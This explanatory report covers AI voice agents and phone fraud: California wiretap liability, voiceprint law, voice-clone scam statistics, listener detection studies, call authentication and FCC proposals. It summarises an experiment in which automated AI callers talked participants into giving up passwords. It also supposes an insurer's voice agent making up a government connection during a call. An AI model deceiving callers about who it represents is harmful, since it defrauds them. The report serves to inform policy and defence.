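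The original bill would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping and recording. That would probably have covered a pizzeria's agent, and perhaps the platform's reuse of the agent's calls. Supporters said CIPA lawsuits had risen from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months, mostly over website tracking. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) accepted that many of these lawsuits were abusive but called the exemption "too blunt", because it could also protect companies that seriously violated people's privacy.

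The final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), concerns only section 638.51, which restricts devices that collect information about who is communicating with whom, rather than what they say. The bill lets only the state attorney general bring a claim under that section against a private company over conduct on a website or app. It also applies to recent lawsuits still pending. In *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026), Fenwick expects the bill to take effect on 1 January 2027. Private plaintiffs can still sue under sections 631 and 632, and lawyers who lose their website cases may turn to cases about telephone calls.

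### What a small restaurant chain could owe

Suppose a chain has three restaurants in California, and each takes 1,000 calls a month through an AI agent. ConverseNow's figures suggest that this is a modest number, since millions of conversations across somewhat more than a thousand restaurants would average more. If no caller consented and each call counted as one violation, the chain's exposure would be:

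3 restaurants × 1,000 calls × $5,000 = $15 million a month, or $180 million a year.

At the GPT-Live and Twilio rates for calls received, 3,000 two-minute calls cost about $350, plus the charge for the text model.

No small chain could pay $180 million, and a court would probably not award it. Some callers would not have said anything confidential, others might have consented, and the judge might not let the callers sue as a class. But plaintiffs do not have to prove actual loss, and a potential award this large gives a defendant reason to settle early.

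The restaurant may be liable even if only the platform reuses the calls, because section 631 also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. A small chain therefore has reason to read its platform's privacy policy before signing up. Taylor and Thompson both used such policies against the companies that wrote them.

The usual recording notice at the start of a call may not be enough to obtain consent. Thompson heard that her call "will be recorded", but she argues that this didn't tell her a separate AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) recommends a notice that callers can't skip, but its sample wording would be open to the same complaint because it only mentions that the call may be monitored or recorded. A safer opening would be something like "I'm an AI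 assistant from ConverseNow, answering for Domino's. We record calls and use them to improve our software." A customer who hears this and continues ordering has probably consented to both the recording and the reuse.

A customer can consent more easily than she can refuse. The agent has to process her speech to recognize a spoken refusal, so a strict rule against processing speech without consent would make one impossible. A recorded notice before the agent joins, with a key to press for a human, would let her refuse without speaking to the agent. But if no human is free, she can only accept the recording or hang up. It would be fairer to let her order without the platform reusing her call for training, which benefits the platform and isn't needed to fill her order.

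### Voiceprints and European data protection

A recording captures what somebody says, while a voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify the speaker. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. *Domino’s Illegally Captures Illinois Customers’ Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says* describes a suit under this law over telephone orders. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge let a separate claim against Meta continue because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained recordings in a way that could identify the speaker.

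An agent can take an order without identifying the customer by voice. The risk comes from extra features, such as recognising regular customers or checking for fraud. A feature that detects when a new person comes to the phone, so that the agent can repeat its disclosure, may also compare voices. A developer could reduce the risk by discarding the voice measurements immediately and never linking them to a name.

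European data protection law covers every recording of an identifiable person, confidential or not. Companies need a legal basis for each purpose and must tell people what they are doing with the data. Consent is only one such basis, and the pizzeria may instead rely on its need to process a customer's speech to fulfil her order. Training the platform's model is a different purpose and needs its own basis. A platform that follows the pizzeria's instructions is a "processor", but it becomes a "controller", with full responsibility, when it decides to use the calls for itself. This resembles the extension test, but the European platform may be able to justify its reuse without the customer's consent, whereas a Californian platform that counts as a third party needs consent from everyone on the call. Using a voiceprint to identify somebody generally requires explicit consent in Europe.

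### When the machine calls the restaurant

In the booking call, the machine calls the restaurant and records the employee who answers. California's law protects her as well, because section 632 refers to "all parties" rather than consumers. It protects her more than the disclosure laws of Maine and Utah do.

An employee who takes a booking after Google's agent announces that the line is recorded has probably consented, but her choice is limited because her employer wants the customers and she can't hang up on every automated caller. If she hands the phone to her manager, the agent may record someone who never heard the announcement, so there is a legal reason to repeat it as well as courtesy.

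Google has a better argument than ConverseNow that it is a party to the call, because it doesn't redirect a call meant for somebody else and its agent says whose assistant it is. In a case about website tracking, the Ninth Circuit held that a party can't be liable for eavesdropping on its own conversation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit* (2025). That holding would help Google under section 631, but Google would still need the employee's consent to record a confidential call.

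A restaurant employee who did not consent to being recorded would have trouble showing a concrete injury in federal court, because the AI agent provides the name and telephone number for the booking and she may do little more than confirm the time. She could try a state court, where she might be awarded $5,000 for one unannounced recording.

Services such as Google's Call for Me, which let users follow a live transcript, are harder to classify. The employee who answers has heard that the assistant is calling for somebody and will expect that person to learn the result, but she may not realise that they are reading her words as she speaks. If the user is a party to the call because the agent is calling for them, nobody is eavesdropping. If only Google is a party, the user looks more like the second listener in *Ribas*. The first view is more sensible because the user asked for the call and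 can take it over at any moment, but the agent could remove the doubt by telling the employee that its user is following the conversation.

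## Impersonation and cloned voices

Impersonation means making somebody believe that a call comes from a particular person or organisation when it does not. It is a separate wrong from hiding that the caller is a machine. If an agent opens with "I'm an AI assistant from your bank's fraud team" and no bank is involved, it would satisfy most of the disclosure duties described earlier but still deceive the customer about who is calling, which matters most to them. An undisclosed booking agent misleads a restaurant about whether the caller is human, but there is a real diner who wants the table.

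Using a cloned voice is not always impersonation. A man who has lost his speech to illness may talk through a clone of his own earlier voice, and his mother is right to think that her son is calling. If he has an AI assistant phone her in that voice with his news, the call still comes from him, so it isn't impersonation. But she wrongly believes she is talking to him, and she can fairly complain that she wasn't told it was an assistant.

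How much a fraudster gains from cloning a voice depends on whom he impersonates. When he poses as a relative, the voice is most of the proof of identity, so a good clone helps him. A fraudster posing as an official rarely needs a clone, since few people know what any particular tax inspector sounds like, and he relies on authority and threats instead. One posing as a company exploits a relationship the customer already has, such as a bank account. Many real companies now use synthetic voices, so a customer who notices one has little reason to be suspicious.

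### What the official figures count

US agencies publish figures on impersonation scams, but it is hard to tell from them how many scams involved AI or even a telephone call. The Federal Trade Commission received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, according to an FTC consumer alert of May 2026. Reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. The FTC announced in June that people lost nearly $1 billion of that to scammers posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to scammers posing as officials. Many of these scams began with a text, an email or a social media post. Reports of scammers posing as officials rose by 40%, partly because of messages about unpaid road tolls.

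The FTC's telephone figure, which Altwlkany and colleagues cite, covers all types of fraud. Calls were the method of contact in 17% of reports, behind email and texts, but they had the highest median loss, at $1,835 compared with $1,000 for texts. Neither total measures losses to impersonation by telephone.

The best official source on AI-related losses is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition to count such losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

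| Category, 2025 | Reports | Reported losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imposter scams | Over 1 million | $3.5 billion | FTC |
| All fraud by telephone | 17% of fraud reports | $1.1 billion | Altwlkany and colleagues |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | FBI |
| Government impersonation, with a mention of AI | 260 | $7 million | FBI |
| All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | FBI |
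| Distress scams, such as a false relative's plea for money | No separate count | Over $5 million | FBI |

The FBI's AI label means only that a complaint refers to AI. Victims who don't notice that a voice is synthetic won't mention AI, and others may mistake a human mimic on a bad line for AI. The first mistake is probably more common, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so its count of 260 government impersonation cases may be too low.

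The FBI's $893 million figure is a poor estimate of what cloned voices cost. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it, and the FBI says that fraud uses AI for mass-produced chat and fake celebrity endorsements as well as voices. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. It estimated that the true cost of all online crime was also about seven times what victims reported. That multiplier may be reasonable for online crime overall, but nobody knows whether it holds for AI-enabled fraud.

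Reported losses from distress scams are less than a hundredth of those from government impersonation, and the FBI doesn't make clear whether every distress scam involved a cloned voice. Some grandparents are surely too embarrassed to report these scams. Even so, callers posing as banks or officials appear to cost the public far more than callers who clone a relative's voice, although cloning gets much of the attention. A law aimed only at cloning would therefore not address most of this fraud.

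### Whether listeners can recognise a synthetic voice

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 people in the United States. Each clip was the opening of a fraudulent call about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery or a prize. Two men recorded half of the clips, and the other half used two commercial synthetic voices with the same scripts, including every "uh" and "um". After each clip, the listeners answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

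Participants identified the clips correctly 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, but they counted every "uncertain" as an error, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. A better measure is sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart regardless of any habit of favouring one answer, and it was about zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

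The listeners mostly explained their answers by citing hesitations, breathing and emotion, which they took as signs of a person. Google's engineers had added "uh" to Duplex's speech eight years earlier, and the cue now seems worthless. Listeners also mistook monotonous human speakers for machines. They were often confident when wrong. Those with cybersecurity training got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

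One listener recognised that a clip was made by a machine but did not detect the fraud, deciding that it was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services".

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 real speakers on 604 listeners. About half of the listeners judged single clips. They recognised 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real, which is only slightly better than guessing. The others heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. They seldom mistook two different people for the same person, even though the researchers had paired similar voices.

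*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026) reported a lower figure from a larger experiment, with 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses.

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because listeners also had trouble with genuine speech. They matched two real recordings of one person in only 69% of responses, because the same voice can sound quite different from one interview to another. Barrington and colleagues had recorded their speakers under much more uniform conditions, and their typical listener matched every genuine pair. In both experiments, clones scored a little over four fifths as high as genuine speech.

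Brief training doesn't seem to help people identify synthetic speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to synthetic speech after training, but the listeners got no better at identifying it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners were consistently biased towards calling clones human, although they did not rate synthetic voices as more real than human ones overall.

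### From the laboratory to a frightened parent

These percentages do not measure how likely a parent is to detect a fraudulent call. Listeners asked to judge whether a voice is real know that some of the voices are synthetic, and Barrington and colleagues also played examples to theirs beforehand. They did not tell the listeners who compared two clips that some might be clones, but those listeners still had to concentrate on the voices. A mother who hears what sounds like her son crying on the telephone has not been asked to assess the audio and is thinking about her son.

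Telephone networks usually remove some of a voice's high frequencies and compress the rest, which may destroy traces of synthesis that a listener with headphones could otherwise hear. Listeners can also blame a bad line for anything that still sounds wrong.

Other differences could work in her favour. She knows her son's voice, whereas in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener failed to name the speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research suggesting that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake his voice for two different people's. That should help her recognise her real son when he has a cold. The same tendency could also lead her to overlook a clone's small flaws, so familiarity may not protect her as much as she expects.

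The person receiving the call can also ask questions, unlike someone listening to a recorded clip. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips made it easier to tell real from synthetic speech, so keeping the caller talking should help a little. Fraudsters create a sense of urgency to prevent such a conversation.

Even listeners with the better laboratory scores would raise too many false alarms. With a score of 67.4% on real voices, a parent would doubt about 33 of every 100 genuine calls from her children, and would soon learn to ignore the doubt. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes more cautiously that listeners keep some sensitivity to synthetic speech, but too little to establish that a voice is authentic. It also recommends that anyone who interprets voice evidence consider synthesis wherever it is plausible. That advice would apply to a recording in which a customer seems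 to consent to sales calls.

### An early test of automated fraud calls

What people do after hearing a voice matters more than whether they recognise it. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, using ViKing, an automated caller built from commercial services that are now old. Vishing, or voice phishing, is tricking people by telephone into giving up information or money.

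Each of the 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, one of them a fraud attempt. They didn't know that the callers were machines. The fraudulent caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number, all of them fictitious. Overall, 52% of participants gave the information away.

The researchers recruited four groups of 60 people and gave each successive group a stronger warning:

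- With no warning beyond an instruction to be professional, 77% disclosed the information.
- When the instructions added that secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers, 58% did.
- When they also gave examples, such as passwords and direct telephone numbers, the figure was 38%.
- When a video added that fraudsters had already targeted the company by telephone, it was 33%.

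Concrete examples seem to have helped more than the story about earlier attacks, though the groups took part one after another and people were not randomly assigned to them. A third of the most strongly warned group still gave the information away. Of the 116 people who didn't, 48 put the caller off rather than flatly refusing, for instance by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help. This is encouraging, because politely stalling is easier than accusing a stranger of fraud.

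The success rates don't transfer to real life. The participants had nothing to lose, and their assigned job was to help callers. But real fraudsters can choose their victims and try again, and today's agents converse much better than ViKing did. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of each successful call at between $0.50 and $1.16. Even if real people were a hundred times harder to fool, a success would cost at most about $116, far below the median loss of $1,835, so cost will not deter this kind of fraud.

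### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone doing business from posing as a government body or a company, or misrepresenting a connection with one. The rule applies whether the speaker is a person or a machine, and whether or not the voice is cloned. The agency can sue in federal court for refunds and for civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

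By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. That is less than 4% of the about $1.9 billion that people reported losing to scammers posing as officials or businesses in 2025 alone.

Several of the cases look more like sales calls than fraud calls. The FTC accused MediaAlpha of a government impersonation scheme to sell health insurance. In April 2026 it alleged that the operators of Innovative Partners had posed as the government and as large insurers to sell plans that lacked the promised coverage. An insurer's AI voice agent could break the same rule if its instructions mention a "federal benefits programme", or if it makes up a connection to the government when a customer asks who is calling. A deployer that checks only the instructions would miss a connection the agent made up during a call.

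The FTC's rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so it does not cover a fraud call in which the caller claims only to be the victim's grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed to forbid impersonation of individuals as well, and to hold liable anyone who supplies goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for unlawful impersonation. In its June 2026 announcement, the agency still described the rule as covering impersonation of government agencies and businesses.

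Extending the FTC's impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals would change little for scam callers, who already commit wire fraud, a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. It would mainly give the FTC a way to recover money for victims when the money can be found. The proposal on suppliers matters more, because suppliers are easier to locate and collect from.

Much would depend on what counts as a "reason to know". A platform whose customer writes "pretend to be her grandson and say you've been arrested" has a reason to know once a person reads the instructions or a filter screens them. A cloning service that lets customers upload any voice without the speaker's permission is a harder case, because it knows that some customers will commit fraud, but so does a company that sells telephones. A sensible reading would consider whether the service had received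 specific warnings, such as complaints about one account, and whether it had ignored simple precautions.

### Laws on voice replicas

Other laws protect people whose voices have been copied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 grew out of the music industry's worries about imitations of singers, but it protects everyone's voice, whether actual or simulated. It also allows suits against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning service can argue that its primary purpose is narration or dubbing, so this provision probably covers only the most blatant products.

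The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images and does not apply to a voice on the telephone.

These laws are poorly suited to fraud calls because they give the claim to the person whose voice was cloned rather than the person who lost money. When a caller uses a clone of a grandson's voice to defraud his grandmother, the grandson could sue over the clone if he knew who made it, but she would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud.

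Pennsylvania made it a crime in 2025 to create or distribute a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure. The offense doesn't depend on who owns the voice, but enforcement still requires catching the person responsible. Election laws can be narrower, as prosecutors found when a New Hampshire jury acquitted the man behind the cloned-voice Biden calls of impersonating a candidate.

### The objection that criminals ignore rules

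Fraudsters will ignore a duty to announce that a voice is synthetic, as the Californian committee that analysed AB 2905 expected. This is less of a problem for the FTC's rule, because some of the people who break it run companies with offices and customers.

Rules can also bind the businesses a fraudster may need, such as a service to clone the voice, a telephone company to carry the call and a bank to move the money. A fraudster can use these businesses without their complicity, and they all respond to fines.

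Cloning services are the easiest for fraudsters to do without of all the services they might use. A service can require the speaker to read out a random sentence before it copies a voice, which would stop a fraudster who has only a clip from social media. But he can instead run a model on his own computer, where no supplier sees what he does with it. Strict rules for commercial services would still stop careless amateurs and leave a record of some other fraudsters, but they would do much less against an organised gang.

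Banks are much harder for scammers to avoid, and they can act no matter what the voice sounded like. Quartz (2026) describes a particularly damaging scam in which a false security alert persuades people to move their money to "protect" it, sometimes with added pressure from a fake government agent. Patty Hsue of the FTC said that victims "really move all of their funds", including retirement accounts. A bank can see that a customer is suddenly emptying several accounts, even though it can't hear the call.

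Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to delay suspicious payments. The rule does not depend on fraudsters obeying the law. American law generally protects customers against transfers they did not authorise, which leaves out most people who were tricked into making the transfer themselves.

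The British approach has drawbacks. Banks will sometimes delay a genuine house deposit, and customers who expect reimbursement may take less care. Some fraud will move to cryptocurrency and foreign accounts, because the scheme doesn't cover payments made that way. It still answers the objection better than any rule about voices, because it also covers fraudsters who pose as officials or banks and don't need a cloned voice to do so.

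Banks also have to stop treating a customer's voice as proof of identity. Tang and Groh warn that a typical voice authentication system would probably accept clones, including some that human listeners would think belonged to someone else. They suggest training systems on human judgments as an extra check, though in their tests the best existing model accounted for only 61% of the variation it could have explained.

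### Detectors, warnings and family passwords

Software can look for traces of synthesis that people miss. Barrington and colleagues noted in 2025 that most such tools analyse a recording afterwards rather than a call in progress. Detection is harder with telephone audio, but still possible. In the telephone part of ASVspoof 2021, a public contest for detectors, the best entry had an equal error rate of 1.3%, meaning it could be set to miss 1.3% of synthetic clips and wrongly flag 1.3% of human ones. In another part of the contest, which used compressed audio from more varied sources, the best rate was 15.6%. Speech synthesis has improved greatly since then, so neither figure reliably indicates how well detectors would perform on today's clones.

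Even a 1.3% error rate would be awkward in daily use. If 10 of every 10,000 calls to a group of families used a cloned voice, the detector would probably catch all ten but also flag about 130 genuine calls, so 13 out of 14 alarms would be false. With a 15.6% error rate, it would catch eight or nine clones and raise more than 1,500 false alarms.

Even an accurate detector would identify synthetic speech rather than fraud. It would flag a clinic's automated reminder and miss a person posing as the tax office. An alarm is most informative when the caller claims to be a relative, since relatives seldom have a reason to sound synthetic. Some relatives do speak through a device, and a telephone should be able to exempt their calls.

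Other systems track what the caller asks for and warn the recipient during the call. This works better against callers posing as officials, because a demand for a password is suspicious in any voice. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a staged call from a supposed prosecutor's office and received different kinds of AI alert as it developed. But they were told beforehand that they might be about to see a scam. People answering a real call get no such hint, so only a trial on live calls could show how much the alerts help.

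A warning system also has to listen to everyone on the line, which raises the question of the second listener again, as in California's wiretap cases. Processing the speech on the phone itself, without storing or sending it, should reduce the legal risk but may not reassure users. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on such apps whose title quotes someone who felt wiretapped despite knowing the data stayed on the phone.

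With an agreed password, family members don't have to judge whether a voice is real. The FBI recommended this in December 2024. A scammer with a perfect voice clone still won't know the password if the family has never posted it or told it to a stranger. There seem to be no good figures on how often passwords work in practice, and they can fail. A grandmother may forget to ask for the password, or may believe a caller who claims to be her grandson and says he can't remember it because he has just been in a car crash.

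Hanging up and calling the grandson on his usual number is probably more reliable, because it requires no preparation and resembles what those 48 participants did when they put ViKing off. If he doesn't answer, she can try his parents. Calling back also works when someone impersonates her bank, with which she has no family password, as long as she uses the number on her card and not one the caller gives her.

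Honest deployers can make impersonation easier to recognize. In June 2026 the FTC and its partners ran a campaign about what real agencies and businesses will "Never Ever" do, such as demand that people move their money. A bank undermines that message if its AI voice agent phones customers to ask for passwords or card details. The agent should instead explain why it is calling, ask for nothing secret, and invite the customer to hang up and call the number on the card.

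## Establishing who is calling

Calling back on a trusted number works because it doesn't depend on anything the first caller said or displayed. Somebody who simply answers the telephone has much less to go on. A patient whose mobile rings with the reminder call might want to know four things:

- The number: whether the call really comes from the number on her screen.
- The holder: whether that number belongs to the clinic.
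- The authority: whether the clinic approved this call.
- The speaker: whether she will be talking to a person or a machine.

STIR/SHAKEN, the system US telephone companies use to sign calls, deals mainly with the number rather than the speaker. When Google's Call for Me phones a restaurant for a diner, the call comes from the diner's own number and with the diner's approval, but a machine is speaking. A fraudster who rents a number and talks through a cloned voice also displays a genuine number.

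### How a provider signs a call

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, explains how it works. For the reminder call, the steps are:

1. The clinic's software asks the originating provider to place the call and display the clinic's number.
2. The provider considers what it knows about the clinic and the clinic's right to use that number, and chooses a level of attestation: A, B or C.
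3. It puts the number, the level and some other details of the call into a small digital token, signs the token with a secret key and sends it along with the request that sets up the call.
4. Any carriers in between pass the token on unchanged.
5. The patient's provider checks the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the signed number on the way, the check fails.

An A means the provider put the call onto the network, knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means the provider knows the customer but has not verified that link. A provider gives a C when it has no relationship with whoever started the call, for example when it receives the call from abroad.

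The signature proves which provider signed the call and that the calling number has not changed since, but the attestation level is only that provider's claim. A provider needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides which providers may have one. In its report on 2025, STI-GA (2026) described adding and removing many providers after FCC orders.

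Even an honest provider can't always give an A. Suppose the clinic got its main number from a local telephone company but places its reminders through Twilio. Twilio knows the clinic but did not issue the number, so it should normally give a B unless it can check the clinic's right to the number in some other way.

If the insurer rents its agent from a platform that buys telephone service in its own name, the originating provider's customer is the platform. An A attestation on the sales call may then mean only that the provider knows the platform and knows that the platform has the right to use the number. The insurer does not appear in the token.

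### Calls that arrive without a signature

The token can travel only on networks that carry calls as internet data, so a call that crosses an older circuit loses its signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, which draws on data from providers that use the company's software, found that 30.1% of calls arrived with an A, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C, so more than half arrived with no signature.

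The largest carriers do much better, signing 86% of the traffic between them in 2024, according to TNS (2025), a company that sells call-analysis services, while the share of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly a quarter. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some of the loss is deliberate, with certain providers routing calls over older circuits to remove their own names from calls they have signed.

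When a call comes from abroad, the US company that brings it into the country, known as a gateway provider, can sign it but usually knows nothing about the caller, so it gives the call a C rating. A fraudster's call would get the same rating as one from an insurer's honest call centre in Manila.

### Why a fully attested call can still be a fraud

A provider can correctly give a fraudster's call an A attestation. Suppose he signs up with the provider, rents a number and calls a grandmother, claiming to be her grandson with a new telephone. The call qualifies for an A because the provider knows its customer and he has the right to use the number. It is still fraud because he is lying about his relationship to her, which the token does not describe.

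Providers also give many A ratings that they shouldn't, as Lingo Telecom did for 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. Nobody has the right to use an invalid number, so all of those ratings were wrong.

Numeracle, which offers its own system for verifying callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A rating. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines false ratings with correct ratings for people who break the law from their own numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and health care companies, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The A ratings on those calls were false, but the B ratings may have been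 accurate, since a phone company that gives a B makes no claim about the number.

A patient can easily think the rating means more than it does. Some phones show a green tick for a call with an A rating, and the FCC worries that people take the tick as a guarantee that the call is not a scam.

One reason for the false ratings is that originating carriers grade the calls they earn money from. Their revenue comes from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity", as Numeracle put it. A carrier that refuses a doubtful customer loses revenue, while the harm from accepting one falls mostly on other companies' customers.

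### From a complaint to the originating provider

If the grandmother reports the fraud, investigators can try to follow the call backwards, a process called traceback. They need her number, the number on her screen and the time of the call. Her telephone company looks up which carrier handed it the call, that carrier names the one before it, and so on until the originating provider names its customer. The Industry Traceback Group, a private body that the FCC oversees, coordinates the requests, and providers must answer within 24 hours. A surviving signature can let investigators skip most of these steps because it identifies the provider that signed the call.

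A traceback works even if the displayed number is fake, which is why it could lead to Steve Kramer after the New Hampshire calls. But it identifies the account behind a call, and that account may be under a false name. The trace may also end at a foreign carrier that ignores American requests, or at a platform whose customer paid in cryptocurrency and has disappeared.

A successful traceback does not by itself stop the next call. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that repeated tracebacks had shown carriers that a provider called SK Teleco was the source of scam calls, but they kept accepting its traffic. ZipDX, a company that also gave the FCC evidence, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The FCC's register of providers had 10,872 entries in April 2026. If ZipDX's sample is at all typical, cutting off a few dozen companies would stop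 more illegal calls than any improvement the other ten thousand could make to their signatures, at least until the same people set up new companies.

### The FCC's three proposals

The FCC has proposed changes affecting the caller name shown on the screen, the customer who places the call and the companies that pass it on.

The first proposal, from October 2025, would add verified names. Receiving providers can already look up the name for a number in commercial databases, but companies that commented on an earlier FCC proposal broadly agreed that these databases are unreliable, and some callers enter misleading names in them. The FCC's public draft, *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), would require a receiving provider that shows the customer any sign of an A-level attestation to also show a caller name that the originating provider has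 verified.

A receiving provider could comply by showing neither the tick nor the name, though the FCC also asked about requiring signed names on all calls over internet-based networks. The rule would also rely on the companies that now give false A ratings to check names. For the sales call, it would have to specify whether the name should be the insurer's or the platform's.

The same proposal would require gateway providers to mark calls from abroad, and receiving providers to show the mark to the person called. The FCC also asked whether to ban foreign calls from displaying US numbers. The mark would help with fraudulent calls from foreign carriers, but a fraudster abroad who rents service from an American internet telephony company may never go through a gateway provider.

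Originating providers already have a general duty to know their customers. In April 2026 the FCC asked, in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), whether know-your-customer rules should require them to collect each new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number. High-volume callers would also give the purpose of their calls and the internet address they call from. Providers would verify these details and look more closely at warning signs such as a virtual office, a brand-new website or payment in cryptocurrency. They would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, to match the time limit for penalising deliberate violations.

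The proposed base penalty for breaking the know-your-customer rule is $2,500 per call, about what a provider would take in from 89,000 two-minute calls at Twilio's listed price. For the 3,978 calls to which Lingo wrongly gave an A-level attestation, the penalty would total $9.9 million, compared with the $1 million Lingo paid to settle. A provider would therefore have a strong reason to turn away a doubtful customer if it expected the FCC to catch it and had the money to pay.

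The May 2026 proposal would require each provider to check the company that hands it calls, a duty known as "know your upstream provider". The provider would have to collect and verify details of that company's owners, managers and recent investigations, monitor the company's traffic, and cut it off if the evidence showed that it was a bad actor. Providers would also have to block unsigned calls at every point on internet-based networks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The company serving the end user directly would have to choose the attestation level. That could reveal the insurer behind its platform, but only if the platform counts as a telephone provider.

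The existing upstream rule covers high volumes of illegal traffic, whereas the new one would cover all illegal calls. This could be a very demanding standard for voice agents, because no carrier can see whether the customer consented to a sales call. Carriers can reasonably look for false numbers, complaints and strange calling patterns, but the FCC should make clear that it does not expect them to check consent for each call.

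None of these three proposals appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The reply period for the customer rules ended on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded know your customer rulemaking proceeding* (2026). On 19 November the FCC did adopt narrower rules on who can get US telephone numbers. They bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. Internet telephony companies must also make new national security certifications before getting numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

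### Cost and privacy

WISPA, a trade association, raised concerns about the burden on smaller telephone companies, many of which rarely serve bulk callers. The VON Coalition and INCOMPAS, which represent internet telephony and other communications companies, suggested guidance instead of fixed duties, with protection from penalties for providers that follow it. The Cloud Communications Alliance wanted to let providers rely on checks that another company had already made.

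The FCC rejected this last idea for now because it could create a loophole, and later providers would indeed inherit the errors of a careless first check. Its answer on cost is less convincing. It expects the extra cost to be minimal because many providers already check their customers, but the cost will fall on those that don't, including small honest companies as well as the ones the FCC wants to catch. The agency is considering lighter duties for low-volume customers, which would deal with much of this problem. It is also considering protection for providers that use effective AI systems to detect bad actors.

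The privacy objection is strongest for ordinary people. If a woman leaves her telephone company after ten years, it could keep her identification details on file for another four. A thief who broke into those files could use them to impersonate her. People who buy prepaid telephones to hide from a violent partner would also have to give an address.

Supporters of the rules, including the American Bankers Association, can reply that banks already collect similar information and keep it for five years after an account closes. But a bank account can be used to move large sums, while an ordinary mobile line can make only a limited number of calls. It would make more sense to require full identification from customers who want to place thousands of calls a day, such as the insurer, and much less from everybody else. Fraudsters might then spread their calls over many ordinary lines, as they already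 do with SIM boxes, which hold large numbers of SIM cards. Providers would therefore also have to watch for bulk purchases.

### Whether other countries do better

For an international study published in 2026, Altwlkany and colleagues at Infobip, a communications company, used the company's spare telephone numbers as a honeypot, meaning numbers that exist only to attract unwanted calls. From June 2025 to February 2026, with two breaks, they recorded calls to about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 numbers elsewhere. After removing callers that appeared only once, they had 8.7 million records of unanswered calls to 65 countries.

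US numbers received 692.6 calls each, compared with 4.25 for numbers elsewhere, a ratio of about 163 to 1. This ratio does not show how much better other countries' rules are, because the US pool changed constantly. Only about 12,000 US numbers were available at any one time, but 240,163 different ones received calls. Some may have attracted calls meant for earlier holders. Among numbers that received any calls, those outside the United States received more, 44.8 each compared with 34.6.

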